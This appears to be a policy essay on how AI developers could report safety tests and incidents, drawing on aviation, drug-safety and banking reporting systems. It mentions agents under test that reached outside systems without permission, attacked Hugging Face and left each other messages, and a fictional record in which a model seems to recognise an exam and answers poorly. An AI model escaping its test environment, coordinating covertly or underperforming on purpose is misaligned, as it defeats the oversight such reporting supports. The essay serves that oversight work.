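### Whether anyone reads it

The aviation system is useful because NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports. At least two analysts read each one. They send out an alert if a hazard looks urgent, and they code selected reports so that others can search them by type of event. They add the codes after the narrative is written, so they can return to the original words when a new question arises. In 2018 Kenneth Kuhn ran topic-sorting software over these narratives, similar to the software used on companies' annual reports. He found connections that the existing categories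 had not shown, including the prominence of two approach paths into San Francisco airport.

NASA warns against using its report totals to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The narratives can show that a hazard exists, but a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have started talking about it.

In some antidepressant trials, codes hid what the narratives recorded. When regulators investigated whether antidepressants made some children suicidal, they found that one manufacturer had filed suicidal behaviour in its trials under "emotional lability", a term for unstable mood. The US Food and Drug Administration then had nine outside specialists reclassify 427 case descriptions from 25 trials, with three specialists reading each one. They identified 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had not labelled as such, and removed the label from 12 others (Posner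 et al., 2007).

The regulator analysed the reclassified cases and estimated the risk at about 4 per cent on the drugs and 2 per cent on a placebo. The narratives had contained the information all along, but finding it required a suspicion and experts with time to read. The experts also had to sort the 427 narratives into standard categories before the regulator could calculate a risk.

Readers with large sums of money at stake don't always read carefully either. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen measured how much the wording of American companies' quarterly and annual reports changed from year to year between 1995 and 2014. Companies that changed their wording did worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed least and bet against those that changed most would have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than standard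 models of risk predicted. Changes to the section on risk factors were especially informative about later returns.

The share price hardly moved when the changed reports came out, which suggests that investors overlooked the changes. Boilerplate is also useful here, because a new sentence is easiest to spot when the rest of the text stays the same. A program could compare two years of an AI developer's risk summaries in seconds. But the result may not carry over fully to AI reporting, because a company that knows its readers run such a program can keep the old wording.

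### Trends in stable fields

Defenders of fixed fields reply that numbers can reveal something nobody foresaw, provided that the same field stays in place long enough. Drug regulators do this every day with coded reports. They compare how often a reaction appears among reports on one drug with how often it appears among reports on all the others:

ratio = (reports of the reaction for this drug ÷ all reports for this drug) ÷ (the same fraction for other drugs)

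If 30 of 1,000 reports on a new drug mention liver damage, against 1,000 of 200,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 3 per cent divided by 0.5 per cent, or 6. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, without having to guess in advance which drug would cause which reaction. They looked for reactions with at least three cases and a ratio of at least 2, and found 481 signals. About 70 per cent were already known reactions, and 17 per cent needed further investigation.

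The method needs a long list of reactions and many reports. California's law defines four kinds of incident, and the state may receive a handful of reports a year, which is too few for any ratio to mean much.

A few unusual entries can be enough to reveal a new risk. In 1981 Sandra Ford, who handled orders for a rarely used pneumonia drug at the US Centers for Disease Control, noticed requests for young men with no known reason for a weakened immune system. These requests were one of the first signs of AIDS. The orders were routine paperwork, but noticing the problem depended on someone who knew what normal orders looked like and on what doctors did or didn't explain.

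AI developers' test scores have no such steady baseline. Suppose a company's score on a hacking test went 31, 34, 38 and then 71 per cent over four quarters. An official would be right to ask why, but the model could just have improved, given how fast scores have risen on other tests. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had brought back the answers and used them, a field for the score would have shown a higher number that looked like progress.

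A field whose normal value is zero avoids this problem:

> Number of times a model under test reached the internet without permission: ____

A company that had noticed three such cases in May would have to enter 3, and an official could find that alarming without knowing the figures for earlier quarters. A monthly return could have prompted questions before the attack in July. Security engineers could have suggested the field years ago, since isolated test environments exist to prevent such cases. But the official would not have learned from the number that the agents were leaving each other messages.

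## Rules that combine forms, text and questions

A count of escaped models would be more useful with a written explanation and someone to answer questions about it. American banks have reported suspected crime this way since 1996, by filling in coded fields, writing an explanation, and answering any questions from investigators.

### Suspicious activity reports

A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it doesn't know who the suspect is. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares it with law enforcement agencies.

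In an invented example, the owner of a nail salon deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days in one week. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The bank enters the owner's name and address, the dates and the total of $38,000. Under "structuring", it ticks the boxes for deposits below the reporting threshold and for a suspicious inquiry about the reporting rules. In the narrative, it explains that the salon usually deposits about $4,000 a week and that the owner had asked a teller what amount would trigger a report.

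The tick boxes let an investigator find every structuring report in the county and pick out those in which a customer had asked about the rules. But only the narrative shows what the owner asked and how far the deposits exceeded the salon's usual takings. According to *Appendix L* of their manual, bank examiners look for who, what, when, where, why and how in the narrative. The bank must also keep its supporting records for five years and hand them over if FinCEN or an investigator asks.

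According to an old BankersOnline notice, *Importance of Accurate and Complete Narratives*, about 1 per cent of reports had neither a category nor an adequate explanation. Usually the bank had ticked "other" and left the line beside it blank. Some banks wrote "see attached" in the narrative box and enclosed a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheets never reached the government's database.

Banks also file too much. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2009 that the number of SARs banks filed each year had risen from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Regulators, investigators and bankers gave two main reasons, that monitoring software flagged more transactions and that public penalties against a few banks had made others examine their customers more closely. An article on Mondaq attributes such defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners. "If everything is important, then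 nothing is important," says an official it quotes from the tax service's criminal branch, which downloads thousands of SARs a month in large districts.

The reviews differ on how much this helps. In a survey GAO published in 2020, more than 72 per cent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the same banking law. But sources told BuzzFeed News that most SARs are never read. Both can be true, because an investigator can search many reports and read only a few. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually don't record which reports helped them, so FinCEN can't tell banks what was useful.

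For the same reason, nobody can say with much confidence whether the fields or the narratives are more useful. FinCEN moved all filers to one electronic form in 2013. *The Universal Suspicious Activity Report and Electronic Filing Have Helped Data Quality*, an audit by the Treasury's inspector general, found that the better fields improved the data but left problems. Investigators also search the narratives, so the Mondaq article advises banks to include account numbers, related companies and the type of business in them.

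An AI regulator won't have the volume problem, because California may receive only a few incident reports a year. Under-reporting is more likely. A bank's main legal risk is failing to file a report, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the reports it does file. An AI developer has no such protection when it volunteers information, apart from the good-faith exception in the state laws.

### Mixed formats made for AI

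Several groups have since designed AI reporting formats that also combine fields and text. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's list of 29 items, which anyone can use to report an incident.

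Two formats from 2026 are machine-readable. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a system for reporting flaws in AI products using JSON, a text format that labels each entry so a program can find it. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, which combine published test results with facts about the test and the model.

| Format | Mostly fields | Mostly text |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM template | Model version, safeguards on or off, number of questions, answer format, score with uncertainty, number of runs, human score | The threat in question, the test's limits, a sample question and answer, how the team settled disagreements |
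| OECD incident framework | Severity, type of harm, country, industry, date, AI system's autonomy | Title, description, steps to reproduce the incident |
| FLARE-AI | Reporter, system, type of flaw, type of impact, time | Description |
| Evaluation Cards | Score, scoring rule, test settings, who ran the test | What the test measures, main caveat |

STREAM has had the most informative trial. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one test in one of the reports, so companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. None of the three reports fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or described the results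 that would have changed the company's conclusion.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the trial tested the checklist but not the template. Scoring also took judgement. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three researchers met to settle disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

One of their examples shows why a correct field may not be enough. In its o3 report, the company stated that it had used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every right answer, and on that one o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A field for answer format would have been filled in correctly, but most readers would still have needed a sentence explaining that scores on the easier version may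 have reached their ceiling.

STREAM also partly addresses the problem of omissions. A company must report any staff disagreement about the results or state that there was none, so readers know that the company at least claims to have considered the question.

The OECD framework is much less demanding. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and the names of the system and its developer are optional. Leaving these optional makes sense for a member of the public who may not know them, but it would be strange in a developer's own report.

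The OECD's categories fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does. They include hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, so an event can qualify without injuring anyone. The OECD also provides a checkbox for incidents linked to several AI systems interacting, with a short space to explain. This would have given someone a reason to mention the messages OpenAI's agents left each other, though the checkbox dates from March 2025, more than a year before the messages began.

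The OECD planned to test the framework by opening its AI Incidents Monitor to public submissions. In January 2026, OECD speakers at a conference in Singapore still described the monitor as a system for tracking incidents in mainstream news (OECD, 2026). There is no sign yet of trial results.

### Can a program read the prose instead?

If a program could extract the score, the tools and the number of attempts from a system card, companies could keep writing prose and researchers could still have their tables. The program would serve the same purpose as the codes that NASA's analysts add to pilots' reports, but would cost less.

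Language models were already fairly good at extracting specific information from documents in 2024. That year, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 extract 16 items from each of ten published clinical trials. It got 96.3 per cent of the 160 items right, and four of its six errors were items it had missed. Maciej Polak and Dane Morgan had GPT-4 collect measurements from materials science papers, then asked it follow-up questions about each one. About 91 per cent of the values it returned were correct, and it found about 88 per cent of the values in the papers.

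Newer models presumably do better, but small error rates compound across fields. If a program gets each entry right 96.3 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete an eight-field record without a mistake about 74 per cent of the time (0.963^8).

AI documentation also seems harder for programs to handle than clinical trials. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a tool that writes model cards from a project's files. Jurors checked each card against the files it cited and found every section correct in 26 of 48 cards. The tool left the section on evaluation datasets empty in 17 cards, compared with 11 of the existing cards. In a similar study, *MetaGAI* (2026), models with fewer than 14 billion parameters consistently failed to produce output in the required structure. Both studies tested writing cards, so they are only a rough guide to how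 well a program would read a frontier developer's safety report, for which nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure.

Better text extraction cannot recover facts that a company never wrote down. If a disclosure says only "The model did not reach any of our thresholds", a program that searches it for the score, the tools and the number of attempts should return "not stated" for all three, because any score it returned would be made up.

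Such gaps are normal. In the collection Reuel and colleagues assembled, every result had a score, but 93.9 per cent lacked the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. No result from an agent test included the limits the agent had worked under. Documentation of the tests themselves was typically about 11 per cent complete.

Facts missing from a report can sometimes be found elsewhere. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues took them from other publications. Readers of the report alone couldn't have known that the model beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. A program could probably look up the scores too, although the human and model scores on the virology test came from different versions of it.

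Vague statements are a harder case because they give the program something to extract. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its model poses low risk to critical infrastructure "per our evaluation". Typically, the method behind such a claim is vague and all the testers work for the company. A program can record the claim as "result: low risk", and the entry will look as reliable as the ones around it.

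The developer, meanwhile, knows how many attempts it allowed and could type the number in a few seconds.

### An illustration: one record for one test

The record below is an illustration that no rule requires, and its company and test are fictional. It covers Developer A's test from the earlier comparison, a biology test in which the model answers the questions itself.

| Entry | Illustrative answer |
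|---|---|
| Model version | Build of 2 February 2027, before refusal training |
| Task set | Written laboratory biology test, version 2, all 100 questions |
| Tools | Web search, code |
| Attempts | 10 per question, any correct answer counts |
| Score and uncertainty | 62% (95% range: 52 to 72) |
| Threshold | Extra safeguards at 65% |
| Decision | Release on 3 March 2027 without extra safeguards |
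| Tester | Company staff, no outside repeat |
| Reasons (text) | The score is below our line. With one attempt and no tools it was 29. A beginner could not tell which of ten answers was right. |
| Unexpected behaviour (text) | On nine questions the model wrote that it seemed to be sitting an exam and then gave very short answers, on all ten attempts. It got all nine wrong. We do not know why. |

A program that compared only the score with the threshold would pass this model. The uncertainty entry is a first reason to doubt that result. If the 100 questions are a sample of all the questions one might ask, the 95% confidence interval is 62 ± 1.96 × √(62 × 38 ÷ 100), or about 62 ± 9.5, and the threshold of 65 lies well inside it.

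The last entry matters more. Without the nine odd questions, the model got 62 of 91 right, which is 68 per cent and above the threshold. Even with them, three more correct answers would have brought it to 65 per cent. An official who read both entries would know to ask the company to reword the nine questions so that they look less like an exam, run them again and send the new score. The company could probably do that in a day.

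Readers could ask that question only because they had both the fields and the text. Outsiders would not have known about the nine questions from the fields alone. If they had read only the text, they would have seen the nine questions as a curiosity, because they couldn't tell how close the model was to the threshold.

The four sets of rules would treat such a record quite differently:

| Instrument | How the record could come in | Could an official ask about the nine questions? |
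|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | The bureau could have sent it as a follow-up question on red-team results | Yes, with seven days for a clarification |
| SB 53 | A company could volunteer it in its transparency report | Not routinely, though the Attorney General can issue a subpoena |
| RAISE Act | As in California, or DIGIT could try to use its power to add requirements | Only if DIGIT first made a rule allowing it |
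| EU Code | A company could put it at the front of each test in its Model Report | Yes, by formal request |

The record would be easiest to introduce in the EU. The Code already requires companies to report nearly everything the record contains, including the margin and the decision, and the five random samples might include one of the odd answers. The AI Office would only need to suggest a layout. The public probably wouldn't see the completed record, though.

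In California the public would see it only from companies that chose to publish it, presumably those with comfortable scores. Cal OES could at least offer the layout as an optional template for the summaries of internal use.

### What it would cost

The burden looks modest. A developer with ten tests would make a hundred entries. Eighty of them go in fields, and the developer already has those answers if it ran the tests properly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own, far more detailed criteria and found that many took only a few sentences.

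A fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden for smaller firms. In its 2020 review, GAO found that, among 11 banks, complying with the banking law cost about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and under 1 per cent at each of the three largest. The state AI laws already exempt smaller developers from the risk summaries, and the same exemption could apply to a record like this.

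Useless fields are also a burden. Banks file a separate form for large cash transactions, and they filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO concluded that FinCEN could drop the form's rarely used fields without making it less useful to investigators. Reuel and colleagues were wary of forms because earlier checklists had duplicated work that developers did for their model cards, and few people used them. The Evaluation Cards therefore draw on information that is already public, which saves developers work but doesn't fill gaps in what they have disclosed.

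Publishing a sample question about a pathogen, or a precise account of how testers got the model to perform at its best, might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let a company withhold such details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. The illustrative record could allow this with one more field naming whoever holds the withheld details. Companies may also call something dangerous because it is commercially valuable, and the independent party could notice this.

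Companies will also learn to write to the template. They could soon enter "None observed" in the box for unexpected behaviour every time, much as some banks wrote "see attached". To make empty answers harder, McCaslin and colleagues replaced broad prompts with narrow ones. For example, instead of asking how a company developed a test, they would ask whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. A similar question for the unexpected-behaviour box would be how many transcripts somebody read, because "None observed" means little if nobody read any.

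A company could also make its numbers look better by picking an easy threshold or by raising the threshold from 65 to 75 the following year. A field for the previous threshold would reveal the increase, but a reader would need an outside standard to judge whether a threshold was too easy, and no form can supply one.

Somebody also has to keep the fields up to date. FinCEN revised its form for banks in 2006, but GAO reported in 2009 that the agency still couldn't use the new version because of its computer systems. Some investigators also feared that the changes would hurt their work. For new kinds of crime, FinCEN now publishes an alert with a key term and asks banks to include it in their reports, so investigators can search for the term without waiting for a new form.

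An AI regulator could borrow this approach. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it could have asked developers to use one agreed phrase in the text box whenever a model under test reached another organisation's systems. If the phrase kept appearing in reports, the regulator could add a field for it to the next version of the form.

Whoever looks after the illustrative record should probably start by adding a human score to compare with the 62.
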